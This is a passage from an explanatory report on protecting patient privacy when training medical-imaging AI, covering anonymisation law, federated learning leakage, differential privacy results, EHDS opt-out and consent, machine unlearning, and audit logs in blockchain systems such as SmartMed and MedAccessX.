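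Jwa and colleagues cite official guidance that merely knowing about studies like Heinrich's does not give a hospital actual knowledge. They conclude that defaced brain scans still count as de-identified in the United States, but would be pseudonymised at best under the GDPR. Their US conclusion rests partly on the low match rates in their simulations, which apply only to faces. Their view of the GDPR predates *EDPS v SRB* and now looks too strict for some recipients.

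US law therefore offers more certainty, because a hospital can work through a list. But the list is a poor guide to the actual risk, since an X-ray can satisfy it and still be easy to match.

### How EUCAIM combines anonymisation with restricted access

Cancer Image Europe has to satisfy the stricter European test. Martínez Martínez and colleagues describe its two-part method. First, each hospital removes direct identifiers before connecting its data. It also strips the headers, makes dates less precise and applies further changes suited to the type of data. Automated checks then estimate the remaining risk. Second, researchers work in secure environments that limit what they can do and prevent them from exporting data. Martínez Martínez and colleagues argue that re-identifying someone under these conditions would take disproportionate effort, and that the data therefore meets the legal standard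 for anonymisation.

The relative approach strengthens their argument, because a user's means of identifying patients depend on the environment as well as the data. If the nodule team can only run approved programs on scans it never sees, it has no practical way to compare them with a named scan. A researcher who can view the scans might recognise a very unusual case or photograph the screen, but searching thousands of scans this way would be impractical.

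The argument fails if a hospital chooses the platform's full-access option and lets the team download scans. The scans would then have to pass the test without the environment's protection, and the matching experiments suggest that many would not. The platform also links records of the same person in different datasets, using codes computed from patients' identifiers. These codes help in following a patient between hospitals, but they create the kind of link that the EDPB's draft addresses, so the hospitals would have to show that users cannot use the link to identify a person.

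Lawmakers have not assumed that a secure environment makes data anonymous. The European Health Data Space requires such an environment for pseudonymised data too, but still treats that data as personal. EUCAIM's approach is probably sound where users cannot see or export scans, but anonymity is judged case by case, and a national authority could disagree. If one did, hospitals that had counted on anonymity might have no patient consent to rely on instead.

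### What model updates and finished models reveal

A federated update shows how a hospital's scans changed the model, and someone who sees it can sometimes reconstruct the scans. For example, one small part of a model might multiply each pixel by a weight and add a constant. If the hospital trains on a single scan for one step, the constant changes by *g*, and each weight changes by *g* multiplied by the brightness of its pixel. If a weight changes by 0.06 and the constant by 0.10, dividing the first change by the second gives the pixel's brightness, 0.6. Doing this for every weight recovers the whole image.

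In practice, hospitals train on many scans over many steps before sending an update, so each update mixes information from many scans. Attackers can still search for images that would have produced the update, or a dishonest coordinator can alter the model to keep each scan's information separate. *Private, fair and accurate* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) reviews such attacks and concludes that federated learning alone leaves training data as vulnerable as central training does. Updates can indeed expose scans that never leave the hospital, but this conclusion goes a little far, because most of the attacks need access to the updates, which hospitals can restrict.

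The finished model can also leak information, and more people are likely to have access to it. Attackers may try to reconstruct typical training images or infer something about a patient. In a membership inference attack, they try to find out whether a particular scan was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. They usually need to have the scan already, so they may learn little. But if the model was trained only on patients with lung cancer, knowing that a patient's scan was in the training data reveals the diagnosis.

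Leaks are more likely when a model has few examples to learn from. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues note that most AI tools approved by the US regulator were trained on fewer than 1,000 cases. Artificial images can leak information too. Khosravi and Schweitzer cite research in which an attacker with enough background data could use a model's generated images to infer who was in its training set.

Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The developer has to consider all the means that it or others are reasonably likely to use. The nodule team therefore has to test the detector against known attacks and keep the results. An access body under the European Health Data Space would need such evidence too, because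 it may release only non-personal data from its secure environment.

### Differential privacy

Testing against known attacks cannot rule out new ones. Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit on what any attacker could learn about one record from the result of a computation. A randomised training procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results:

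Pr(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

Differential privacy requires training to produce almost the same range of models, with almost the same probabilities, whether or not a given scan is included. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the probabilities can differ, so a smaller value means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit.

The software works out how each image would change the model and shrinks any change that is too large, so that no single image can have much influence. It then averages the changes and adds random noise to hide the influence that remains.

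Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost with differential privacy, using 193,311 chest X-rays from 45,016 patients at a hospital in Aachen, Germany. They trained models to detect eight findings, such as fluid around the right lung, and tested them on 39,809 of the images. The table also shows, for each ε, how sure an attacker could become that a scan was in the training data after starting out 50% sure. This calculation ignores δ, which was about six in a million.

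| ε | Largest ratio between the probabilities (e^ε) | How sure the attacker could become | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 1.34 | 57% | 0.831 |
| 7.89 | about 2,670 | 99.96% | 0.874 |
| No differential privacy | No limit | No limit | 0.897 |

The strong guarantee lowered AUC by 0.066, which could mean many missed or false findings. The weaker one lowered it by only 0.023, but its limit on what an attacker could learn about patients is very loose. It may still be worth having, because that limit describes the worst case. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, differential privacy stopped actual attempts to reconstruct images.

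Even the stronger guarantee applies to each image separately, so it may protect patients with several images less. The patients had about four X-rays each on average. For someone with four, the effective ε could be up to four times as high, or 1.16, and the attacker could become about 76% sure. The models also started from parameters trained without noise on MIMIC-CXR, the public X-ray database, so the method did not protect the patients in that database.

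The team also used 1,625 abdominal CT scans to train models to detect pancreatic cancer. With ε at 8, the AUC was not significantly lower than without differential privacy, but the test set had only 325 scans, which may have been too few to detect a modest difference. With ε at 1.06, the AUC was still 0.956.

The noise mostly did not hurt small groups more than others, although in principle it could, because the model has fewer examples of them to learn from. In the X-ray study, the models were slightly less accurate for patients over 70 with or without differential privacy. They did relatively better for patients under 30, the smallest age group, as privacy increased, perhaps because these patients' X-rays are easier to read. Differences between men and women were small and showed no trend as privacy increased. In the smaller CT study, the models began to do relatively worse for older patients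 at the strictest privacy settings.

The findings that were hardest to detect without noise lost the most accuracy with it, and the number of examples made little difference. This is a problem for the nodule team because small nodules are hard to detect. The researchers compared patients by age, sex and other illnesses, so noise could still do more harm to a group such as Hospital C's patients with tuberculosis scars.

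### Secure aggregation and oversight

The hospitals could also hide their updates from the coordinator. In secure aggregation, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds it to its contribution and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the coordinator adds everything up. With the contributions from the earlier example of federated averaging, this might look as follows:

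| Hospital | Contribution | Masks | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | + 5.20 + 2.70 | 8.20 |
| B | 0.12 | − 5.20 + 8.10 | 3.02 |
| C | 0.18 | − 2.70 − 8.10 | −10.62 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The coordinator gets the correct average but learns nothing else about any hospital's contribution. Real systems draw the masks from a much larger range and mask every parameter. They also need a way to recover if a hospital drops out partway through, because its masks would no longer cancel.

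Secure aggregation gives weak protection in a small group. In a group of three, Hospitals A and B can work out C's contribution by pooling their own and subtracting them from the total. With only two hospitals, each can always work out the other's contribution. Secure aggregation also does not prevent leaks from the combined model, so it cannot replace differential privacy.

Secure aggregation also makes oversight harder, because the coordinator cannot inspect individual updates. In the FLIP study, a faulty preparation step fed sideways X-rays to the model without causing an error message. If this happened only at Hospital C, a coordinator who could see its updates might notice that they differed sharply from the others. With secure aggregation, the coordinator would see only that the joint model had got worse. The same applies if someone at a hospital deliberately sends updates that make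 the detector miss certain nodules.

The coordinator could look for the source of the problem by leaving out one hospital at a time, but comparing a round with Hospital C to one without it would reveal much of what the masks were meant to hide. Hospitals can instead test the joint model on their own scans and use cryptographic proofs that no update exceeds an agreed size. These checks would catch crude errors, but a small harmful change could pass both.

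Whether the coordinator should see each hospital's updates depends on whether the hospitals worry more about a prying coordinator or a faulty participant. For three hospitals and a university bound by contract, faults seem the greater risk, so it might be better to let the coordinator see the updates and have each hospital add noise before sending them. The noise would reduce accuracy somewhat, especially at Hospital C, which has the fewest scans to hide each one among.

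### What to add to local storage

Keeping scans in the hospital protects patients mainly because outsiders don't get a copy they can search, match or pass on. A custodian's secure processing environment can also prevent this if it blocks exports. Local storage protects patients better if someone breaks into the central system, but it is no better at controlling what approved users can see or what a trained model reveals.

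Hospitals A, B and C would therefore need to restrict the nodule team to approved programs wherever possible, and let it view only a small sample to check the scans. They should also decide before training who will receive the detector. If the team publishes the whole model, anyone can attack it for as long as they like, and nobody can take it back. The team could instead run the detector on its own server and return only results, which would let it limit the number of queries and shut out a user who seems to be probing for training data. But other hospitals would then have to send their patients' scans to the university for analysis, creating a new privacy risk for those patients.

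## Can consent and refusal be enforced across institutions?

Restricting what researchers can see and export protects patients whose scans are in a training set, but some patients do not want their scans included at all. Others accept university research but object to companies using their scans. Whether hospitals can honour these wishes depends partly on the legal grounds for including a scan, because patients who were never asked for consent cannot withdraw it.

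### Legal routes into a training set

| Route | What the patient does at the start | What she can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Agrees to a named project | Withdraw from that project |
| Broad consent | Agrees to an area of research | Withdraw from the whole area |
| Waiver from an ethics board | Nothing | Depends on the country and the board's conditions |
| Research or public-interest grounds in EU law | Nothing | Object, giving reasons, which the data user may be able to override |
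| Use subject to opt-out | Nothing | Opt out of future projects without giving a reason |

A project may need more than one of these. An ethics board decides whether a study is acceptable without consent, but the GDPR separately requires a legal basis for using personal data and a further ground for using health data. Baker Botts' *EDPB issues draft guidelines for use of personal data for scientific research* lists the possible grounds for research as explicit consent, EU or national law, and the patient having clearly made the data public. Patients rarely make their medical images public, so hospitals need either explicit consent or a suitable law.

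The EDPB (2026) explains in a factsheet on its draft research guidelines that hospitals may presume research is compatible with the purpose they collected the data for, even if that was treatment. Hospital A would not have to justify the change of purpose, but it would still need a legal basis and safeguards.

Specific consent gives patients the clearest choice, but researchers can ask for it only once they know what they want to do. Broad consent can cover lung research, for example, before anyone has thought of developing a nodule detector. According to Hogan Lovells, the draft guidelines accept both broad consent and dynamic consent, in which researchers ask about each project as it comes up. The guidelines also accept that commercially funded work can be scientific research, so a company developing the detector could use either kind of consent.

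Researchers usually use old scans under a waiver of consent. Ethics boards grant these waivers because the patients undergo no extra procedure and many have moved or died since their scans. In the United States, a board can waive consent only if, among other conditions, the study poses minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver. The lack of an extra procedure is good reason to think that patients face no new physical risk, but it doesn't affect the risk to their privacy.

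Consent and ethics approval requirements vary widely between countries. Khosravi and Schweitzer report that some countries require no formal ethics approval for research on existing data, while in others patients sign a blanket consent when they enter the health system. They consider both practices ethically troubling but note that both reduce bias in the data.

A waiver is less useful in the EU, where most countries require explicit consent for research on pseudonymised data, according to Martínez Martínez and colleagues. A hospital without consent can anonymise its scans, as Cancer Image Europe's members do, or look for a national law that permits the research. From March 2029, the European Health Data Space (EHDS) will offer another route that does not require consent.

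### The European opt-out

Under the EHDS, access bodies can approve research on patients' data unless the patients have opted out. Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026) give non-binding advice on how this should work in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*. They stress that not opting out doesn't count as consent, or even as presumed consent. The hospital supplies the scans because the law obliges it to, and the opt-out is a safeguard. The nodule team still needs its own legal basis, which it must explain if it applies for pseudonymised scans.

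A patient can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision. If she reverses it, new projects can use her scans, including those made while the opt-out was in force. An opt-out should remain valid after death, although Misek and colleagues note that the regulation is unclear on this and that national law may have to settle it.

The main limit of an opt-out is that it affects only permits approved after it. If the access body approves the nodule project on Monday and a patient opts out on Tuesday, the team can keep using her scan. Misek and colleagues count an opt-out from the moment the system records it, so a paper form posted the Friday before could also arrive too late. The European Union's article on the opt-out does not mention permit extensions, so if a patient opts out a day late, her scan could conceivably stay in use for 20 years, the maximum length of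 an extended permit.

Misek and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that removing people from an approved dataset would make the results impossible to check. That is a good reason to keep an unchanged copy for checking, but a much weaker reason to continue training new versions of a detector on the patient's scan.

An opt-out also applies only in the country where the patient makes it. If Hospitals A and B are in one country and C is in another, a patient of all three must opt out twice. Countries may also offer different choices, such as excluding only images, only certain hospitals or only certain purposes. If A's country lets her exclude just her images but C's offers only a complete opt-out, she would have to withhold all her data in C's country to keep her scans out of research in both. Misek and colleagues recommend a small number of meaningful options but do not resolve the differences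 between countries. Patient advocates writing in BBMRI-ERIC's *Opt-out from secondary use under the EHDS Regulation* (2025) accept that national law governs the opt-out but would like countries to implement it similarly.

Countries can let a public body with public-health duties, or someone working on its behalf, use data from people who have opted out for certain public-health purposes or for research "for important reasons of public interest". The applicant must justify the request and show that it cannot get the data another way in time. A company developing a nodule detector for sale would not qualify, but a company commissioned by a national screening programme might.

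Two gaps in the opt-out could surprise patients more than these exceptions. First, it covers only the EHDS, so research under other laws can continue. Second, it covers only some anonymised data. Misek and colleagues explain that anonymising a scan for an EHDS project is itself a use of personal data, so whoever prepares the dataset must first remove people who have opted out. But the opt-out does not cover data that a hospital anonymised earlier or for another purpose, so a patient could opt out and her scan could still lawfully be on Cancer Image Europe, if the platform is right that its data are anonymous.

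Somebody has to keep a list of patients who have opted out, and the list is itself sensitive. Misek and colleagues would restrict the list to the access body and, where necessary, the hospital preparing the data. The system must also be able to reproduce the list as it stood on the date of each permit. If hospitals filter the data, the access body does not need patients' names. But a hospital that has destroyed the link between research codes and patients may be unable to find the scans to remove, and the regulation does not require it to keep extra information just for this purpose. TEHDAS2 therefore recommends reversible pseudonymisation where possible.

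### Permissions that software can read

An opt-out is a simple instruction, but consent forms contain conditions that someone has to compare with each request. If those conditions stay in a filing cabinet at Hospital B, they are easily lost when the scans move. Machine-readable terms, which are standard codes describing what users may do with a dataset, travel with the scans.

The best-known set is the Data Use Ontology, which the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health developed mainly for genetic data. It has a few codes for the main permission, such as general research, health research or research on a particular disease. Further codes add conditions, including ethics approval, a time limit or non-commercial use. The three hospitals might describe their chest CTs like this:

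| Hospital | What patients agreed to | Main permission | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any medical research | Health research | None |
| B | Non-commercial cancer research | Research on a disease: cancer | Non-commercial use only |
| C | Any research that an ethics committee approves, until 2030 | General research | Ethics approval; time limit |

The nodule team describes its project with the same vocabulary: research on lung cancer, non-commercial, with ethics approval, ending in December 2029. The software first checks whether the purpose falls within each permission. A list of diseases records that lung cancer is a kind of cancer, so Hospital B's permission covers it. Consent to lung cancer research alone would not cover research on other cancers. The software then checks the conditions one at a time, and the request passes at all three hospitals. If the team later asks to study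 heart disease in the same scans, the software rejects the request at Hospital B because the permission there doesn't cover it.

This should save committees a lot of reading, and it applies the same logic to every applicant. But the software compares only the codes, which a person has to choose.

Vague purposes are hard to translate into codes. "Improving patient care" could mean almost anything, and even "cancer research" is debatable for a detector that finds all lung nodules, since most nodules are harmless. It is also unclear whether patients who agreed to medical research agreed to software development. The Data Use Ontology has a code that rules out general methods research, including the development of algorithms. But a hospital can apply that code confidently only if its consent form addressed the question, and most old forms were written before the question came up.

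Commercial partners cause a different problem. The ontology distinguishes between non-profit organisations and non-commercial use, and the nodule project could easily meet one condition without the other. If the university trains the detector and a company sells it, the applicant is a non-profit organisation but the use is arguably commercial. A team that had no partner when it applied could also sign a licensing deal two years later, and the software would not detect the change unless someone updated the request.

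Consent forms also differ within a hospital. Hospital A might have used one form until 2015, a stricter one afterwards and a waiver for its oldest scans. A single code for the whole archive would either violate the terms some patients agreed to or exclude scans that others were willing to share. The hospital can avoid this by attaching terms to each patient's scans, but then someone has to find and interpret thousands of forms. BioWallet records consent in machine-readable form, which avoids that work for new patients but not for the old scans that most projects want.

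Finally, a secure processing environment or a federated node can block a program whose purpose does not match the codes, but once a researcher has downloaded the scans, compliance depends on her keeping to the terms she agreed to.

### When a patient objects after training

Suppose a woman has had one chest CT at Hospital A and one at Hospital C, in a different country. The nodule team has trained a first version of its detector on both hospitals' scans and plans further rounds of training. In June she tells Hospital A that she does not want her scans used for AI.

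The hospital must first determine which right the patient is using. If the project relied on her consent, she can withdraw it, and further use on that basis must stop, although the earlier training remains lawful. If it relied on public or legitimate interests, she can object under the GDPR, but she must give reasons related to her situation. The EDPB notes that researchers may reject an objection in some cases where the work serves the public interest. An EHDS opt-out requires no reason but does not affect existing permits. Misek and colleagues point out that patients will often express a general wish without knowing which law applies, and that a GDPR objection does not automatically trigger an EHDS opt-out, or vice versa.

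In the table, the custodian is an EHDS access body that issued permits before June. Under the other three positions, the project relied on the woman's consent, which she has now withdrawn.

| | Custodian | Federation | Shared ledger | Patient control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source images | Stay in both archives for her care | Stay in both archives | Stay in both archives | Stay in the archives, if hospitals store them |
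| Research copies | May stay until the permits end | Each hospital deletes its own | Whoever holds them must delete them | Whoever holds them must delete them |
| Pending training rounds | May still use her scans | Each hospital leaves her out | Leave her out if hospitals check the ledger each time | Leave her out if hospitals check her permission each time |
| Log entries | Stay for at least a year | Stay for as long as each hospital's rules require | Stay permanently | Stay permanently if they are on a ledger |
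| Finished model | Stays as it is, if the reviewers were right to release it as non-personal | May need retraining if it contains her personal data | Same as federation | Same as federation |

The custodian has the simplest procedure but, in this case, the weakest result. The woman must opt out in both countries, and even then her scans can remain in the project. She could also send an objection directly to the team under the GDPR, but the team sees only codes and would need help from the hospitals or the access bodies to find her scans. An opt-out works much better for the next project, because the access body in each country can exclude her scans at every hospital there.

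Federated training makes it easier to keep a patient's scans out of the next training round if she opts out, because the hospitals still control the scans. Hospital A can remove hers the same day. Hospital C will keep using its scans of her until someone tells it to stop, and A may not know that she was ever a patient there. Cancer Image Europe's codes for linking a person's records could help A's request reach C. Without such a code or a list linking names to research scans, C's staff might have to search the research scans for one that matches the CT stored under her name, which would re-identify her.

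If both hospitals had recorded their permissions for her under one identity, a ledger could inform Hospital C and every other member of her withdrawal within seconds or minutes. However, the hospitals' computers would still have to check the ledger. Checking only once, at the start of a project, saves time but would miss a withdrawal in June. Checking before each training round would catch it and add only seconds to a process that may take hours.

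Patient control shortens the first step because the woman can revoke permission on her phone without writing to anyone. After that, she depends on the same checks. In Jabarulla and Lee's system, the student could still open the file encrypted for her use. Under any arrangement, nobody can be sure that a researcher has deleted a downloaded scan.

Hospitals should normally keep log entries under all four positions. If Hospital A deleted every entry about the woman's scan from its access log, it could no longer show that it had her permission before June, and she could no longer find out who had used the scan. The hospital can replace her name with a code and restrict who reads the log. It should also decide in advance when to delete the entries, though a ledger can make deletion difficult.

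### Erasure and permanent ledgers

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent and the holder has no other legal ground for keeping the data. An exception covers research that erasure would probably make impossible or seriously impair. A blockchain, however, is useful because nobody can quietly remove an entry. Kotter and colleagues state that members cannot remove or change blocks once written, but they also cite Dwarna, a biobank consent project, as evidence that blockchain can make it easier to comply with the right to erasure. Both claims can be true only if the personal data are stored outside the blockchain.

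The usual remedy is to keep personal data off the ledger. The hospital stores the scan, the patient's name and the signed consent in ordinary systems, where it can correct or delete them, and the ledger holds only a hash. Esperança and colleagues designed BioWallet this way and emphasise that clinical data remain correctable.

A plain hash can still identify a patient. If a ledger contains hashes of eight-digit patient numbers, a computer that calculates ten million hashes a second could try all 100 million possible numbers in ten seconds. Anyone who already knows a patient's number needs to calculate only one hash to check whether that patient is in the ledger.

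A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. Hospital A could give each patient a separate random key and store it outside the ledger. To carry out an erasure, it would delete the woman's key and the records behind the hash. Her entry would remain in the ledger, but nobody could work out that it was hers. A cryptographic commitment has a similar effect. It uses a secret random number that the hospital can later reveal to prove what it recorded, or destroy to make proof impossible.

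EDPB's *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), finalised on 7 July, favour this approach. According to El Derecho's *El Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos aprueba las Directrices* (2026), they advise against storing readable personal data on a blockchain and recommend keeping identifying data in conventional systems, with only proofs such as keyed hashes or commitments recorded on the blockchain. People keep their rights to access, correction, objection and erasure whatever technology an organisation chooses. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports that the final version changed very little from the April 2025 draft, and that the board does not accept blockchain's difficulties as an excuse for non-compliance.

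The board also prefers permissioned blockchains, which admit only approved members. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) argues that they make it easier to allocate responsibilities and meet other GDPR requirements. This is a reason to prefer a hospital consortium's blockchain to an open network such as public Ethereum, but not to prefer a blockchain to an ordinary database.

The remedy has two weaknesses. First, the rest of an entry may identify the patient even if the hash does not. If the ledger shows that one unnamed person allowed a lung cancer clinic, a fertility clinic and a particular village doctor to see her scans, a neighbour might guess who she is. The hospitals would need to keep such details off the ledger too, which leaves less for the smart contract to check. Second, deleting the key destroys the evidence of consent along with the link to the patient. Hospital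 A would have to keep the key for as long as it might need to defend its use of the scan, so erasure could come years after the request.

### What machine unlearning can show

None of this changes the finished detector. If the detector is legally anonymous, the woman has no right to have her influence removed from it, though the team might still want to respect her wishes. If it is not, the team may have to act. Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples.

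The only straightforward way to remove the influence of a patient's scans from a trained model is to train it again without them. This removes their influence completely, provided that the team starts from parameters the scans never affected. Retraining can be expensive, and in a federation every hospital has to take part again. If the model is already in clinical use, its replacement may also need new tests before doctors can rely on it.

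The team can reduce the retraining each withdrawal requires by planning ahead. It could divide 10,000 scans into ten groups, train a separate model on each and let the ten models vote. The woman's two scans would be in at most two groups, so the team would have to retrain at most two of the ten models. But each model learns from only 1,000 scans. If a type of nodule appears in one scan in 5,000, the whole collection contains about two examples, and at least eight of the ten models will be trained without one.

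Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead. One approach trains it a little further to perform worse on the unwanted scans. Another subtracts a hospital's past updates, which is inexact because the other hospitals computed their later updates from a model that the subtracted updates had already changed.

Researchers can state the goal precisely with the same mathematics as differential privacy. Let *M*(*D*) be a model trained on dataset *D*, *x* the woman's scans and *U* the unlearning procedure. For any set *S* of possible models, the procedure should satisfy:

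Pr(*U*(*M*(*D*), *x*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*M*(*D* without *x*) ∈ *S*) + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are small, the altered model is almost indistinguishable from one never trained on her scans. Researchers have proved such guarantees for simple models, but the proofs rely on assumptions that generally fail for the large neural networks used to interpret scans.

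Without a proof, the team has to rely on tests, which are better at exposing failure than at establishing success. If a membership inference attack can still identify the woman's CT as training data after unlearning, the method has not worked, but if the attack fails, a stronger one might succeed. Her scans may also have been barely detectable before unlearning. If the attack was right 51% of the time before and 50% afterwards, the drop is no evidence of removal, because her scans had so little visible effect on a detector trained on 10,000 scans.

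Hospital C also cannot confirm the removal by inspecting the detector's parameters, because different training sets can produce almost identical parameters. It would need trustworthy records of how the team retrained the detector, or would have to observe the retraining. Unlearning can even reveal information about the patient, because someone who has both versions of the detector can compare them and look for what changed. The old version will also keep working at any hospital that has kept a copy.

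Strong differential privacy offers part of the same protection in advance, because it limits each patient's influence on the model and so leaves little to remove if a patient withdraws. But it would make the model less accurate for every patient, even if no one withdrew.

A cheaper policy would be to collect withdrawals and exclude those patients the next time the team trains the detector from scratch. The team would need to record which scans went into each version, and the hospitals would have to agree on a maximum wait before training began. The woman's scans would then stop influencing new versions within a known time, but she would have to accept that the current version stays in use until its replacement is ready.

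## Do access records make data users accountable?

A team that promises to leave withdrawn scans out of its next detector must know which scans went into the current one, and someone outside the team must be able to check. Suppose the nodule team trains version 3 of its detector in January 2030, and Hospitals A, B and C send an auditor in 2032. She must establish who trained it, on which images, for what approved purpose and under whose permission. She must also establish whether the access log is complete and unaltered, who was supposed to read it, and who could have stopped the training.

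### Legal duties to keep records

The GDPR's accountability principle requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, but the regulation does not list what an access log must contain. Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues (2026), in *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies*, argue that organisations rely on logs to demonstrate compliance, and that logs also support their duties to secure systems and keep records of how they process personal data. These processing records describe an organisation's activities in general terms, such as "research on chest CTs", so the auditor could not use them to find out which scans the team used.

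The European Health Data Space rules require secure processing environments to keep identifiable logs of access and activities for as long as needed to verify and audit the processing. Access logs must be kept for at least a year, and access bodies must correct any faults found in regular audits.

Lehväslaiho and colleagues offer non-binding guidance on how to put this into practice. An environment would record at least logins, access to data, imports and exports, and any change an administrator makes to permissions. It would have an internal audit every year and an outside one at least every three years, with extra audits after serious incidents. If a researcher works under two permits at once, the operator would have to keep her access under each one separate. This would help an auditor judge why the researcher opened a scan, because the auditor could see which permit she was using at the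 time.

The one-year minimum is short for AI because a detector may stay in use much longer. If the operator deleted the January 2030 access log after a year, it would be gone a year before the auditor arrived. Lehväslaiho and colleagues recommend keeping logs for five years, which would be enough in this case.

In the United States, the HIPAA security rule requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient information and to review those records regularly. Another HIPAA rule lets patients ask for an account of disclosures of their information over the previous six years, with the date, recipient, information and purpose of each. Hospitals can leave out disclosures for treatment and those that the patient authorised. They must include disclosures for research under a waiver of consent, but if a project involved 50 or more people, the hospital may instead list the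 projects that might have used the patient's records. The rule does not cover de-identified data, so the account would not show a patient that their de-identified CT had helped to train the detector.

### What a hash chain can expose

A hash chain helps mainly with one of the auditor's questions, whether anyone has altered the log. The software computes each entry's hash from its contents and the previous hash:

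*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to work out by hand. A toy function can show the principle: multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the entry and keep the last three digits. Starting from zero, three entries about the doctoral student give these hashes:

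| Entry | What the log records | Original hash | Hash if someone changes 45 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: opened 120 scans | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 4 March: exported 45 files | 885 | 845 |
| 3 | 5 March: opened 80 scans | 275 | 995 |

If someone changes the 45 to 5 but leaves the old hashes in place, the auditor will calculate 845 for entry 2 and find 885 in the log. A more careful forger would also recalculate the hashes of entries 2 and 3, making the log internally consistent. The auditor would then notice the change only if someone had kept the original final hash, 275, where the forger could not reach it. She would also need that hash to notice that someone had deleted entry 3, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain on their own.

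The toy function is easy to cheat because the forger could bring the final hash back to 275 by also changing the 80 in entry 3 to 360. Nobody knows a practical way to make such a compensating change with SHA-256.

Either a consortium blockchain or a nightly exchange of hashes would put the final hash out of a single forger's reach.

However, a hash chain preserves false entries along with true ones, including any made under a borrowed account, as at UK Biobank. Account sharing may be common in hospitals too. *Decentralized security in blockchain-based digital health systems* (de R. dos Santos, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) states that members of the same team in some healthcare units share their login details, which makes the access logs unreliable.

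The chain also doesn't reveal actions that nobody recorded, such as copying a patient's details from the screen into an outside AI tool. The auditor can look for some missing entries by comparing records that different people keep. If Hospital A's archive sent out 4,000 scans and the project's log lists 3,990, somebody has to explain the other ten. But the comparison offers little protection if one administrator controls both records.

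### SmartMed

Developers of blockchain systems often present the access log as a main benefit, but they tend to test other things. De R. dos Santos and colleagues built SmartMed, in which a smart contract decides who may see medical records and the blockchain logs every request, granted or refused. When a user asks for a record, Keycloak, an open-source program that manages logins, passes the request to the contract, which in the full design considers who wants what, where, when, why and how. These details cover much of what an auditor needs to know.

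The team tested a much simpler contract, which checked only whether the user's email address belonged to an approved domain. Under this rule, Hospital A would have to admit everyone at the nodule team's university or no one, and the log could not show whether a user had any connection with the project.

The team compared three blockchain platforms on one notebook computer. For each, they sent 1,000 requests one after another and repeated the test 30 times:

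| Platform | How the nodes agree | Test network | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Proof of work | Four nodes | About 10 seconds |
| Hyperledger Besu | Approved nodes validate the blocks | Four nodes | About 2 seconds |
| Hyperledger Fabric | An ordering server arranges the entries | Nodes for two organisations and one ordering server | About 13 milliseconds |

Fabric was clearly the quickest in this test, but the networks differed in size and design, and everything ran on one computer, without the delays there would be between hospital sites. Fabric's 13 milliseconds also may not include the time needed to make a log entry permanent. Fabric collects entries into blocks, and by default its test network waits up to two seconds for a block to fill, so the user may have got an answer before the network recorded the request. A crash in between could leave the auditor with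 no record of the access.

The results for transactions per second are harder to interpret because the text and the caption contradict each other. According to the text, Fabric's rate was almost three times that of both other platforms, but according to the caption, Besu's rate was 100 times that of Ethereum.

De R. dos Santos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate SmartMed's security, check systematically that it enforces its rules correctly, or connect it to a working hospital system. Patients and staff cannot withdraw access themselves, so a manager has to rewrite the contract's policy. In a comparison with other systems, the team lists self-sovereign identity, in which people hold their own credentials, as part of SmartMed, but later describes it as future work.

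The same comparison covers three earlier systems for medical records. According to de R. dos Santos and colleagues, the developers of AuditChain and Ancile showed that their systems worked but did not measure their performance, and FHIRChain had no experimental evaluation. None of the three had a security evaluation under realistic conditions. This is a small selection, but it includes AuditChain, whose sole purpose is to audit access.

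### MedAccessX

*MedAccessX* (Shi, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that controls access to data from connected medical devices, such as heart monitors. It uses four smart contracts: one lists the users, one lists the files, one holds the access rules and one handles requests. The rules combine roles and attributes, so when a doctor asks for a patient's data, the contracts check her role and department against the type of data and its owner. They then record the access or refusal and, if she has permission, give her the file's address in IPFS, the distributed storage network that Jabarulla and Lee also used.

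They tested it on a simulated blockchain on one server, with up to 2,000 transactions. They varied the number of "nodes" from one to 20, but these seem to have been accounts sending requests at the same time, not institutions with their own copies of the ledger. With 20, the system's rate of handling access requests became erratic, and the team concluded that the system was reaching its limit. Attribute-based rules took longer and cost more in transaction fees than role-based ones. Installing all four contracts would cost about $155 at the prices they assumed. They report a computing time of 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 0.11 to 1.79 milliseconds for four earlier systems.

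These results show that the software is cheap to install but provide little evidence that it would expose misuse. Shi and colleagues recognise that an insider might sell data they are allowed to see. The insider's access would look like anyone else's in their log, because the rules do not depend on the user's project or purpose.

The log records only that the contract released a file's address. Someone who kept the address could apparently download the file again without going through the contract, and the log would not record the second download. It could also be hard to follow one person through the log. MedAccessX computes each user's ID partly from her role and department, so a doctor who moves from cardiology to radiology gets a new ID, which an auditor would have to link to the old one.

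### How much speed and cost matter

Slow logging can weaken accountability because developers may record fewer events and staff may look for ways around the system. Speed also matters when someone withdraws permission, since the change has to reach every hospital before the next use. For research, however, a ten-second delay is usually acceptable.
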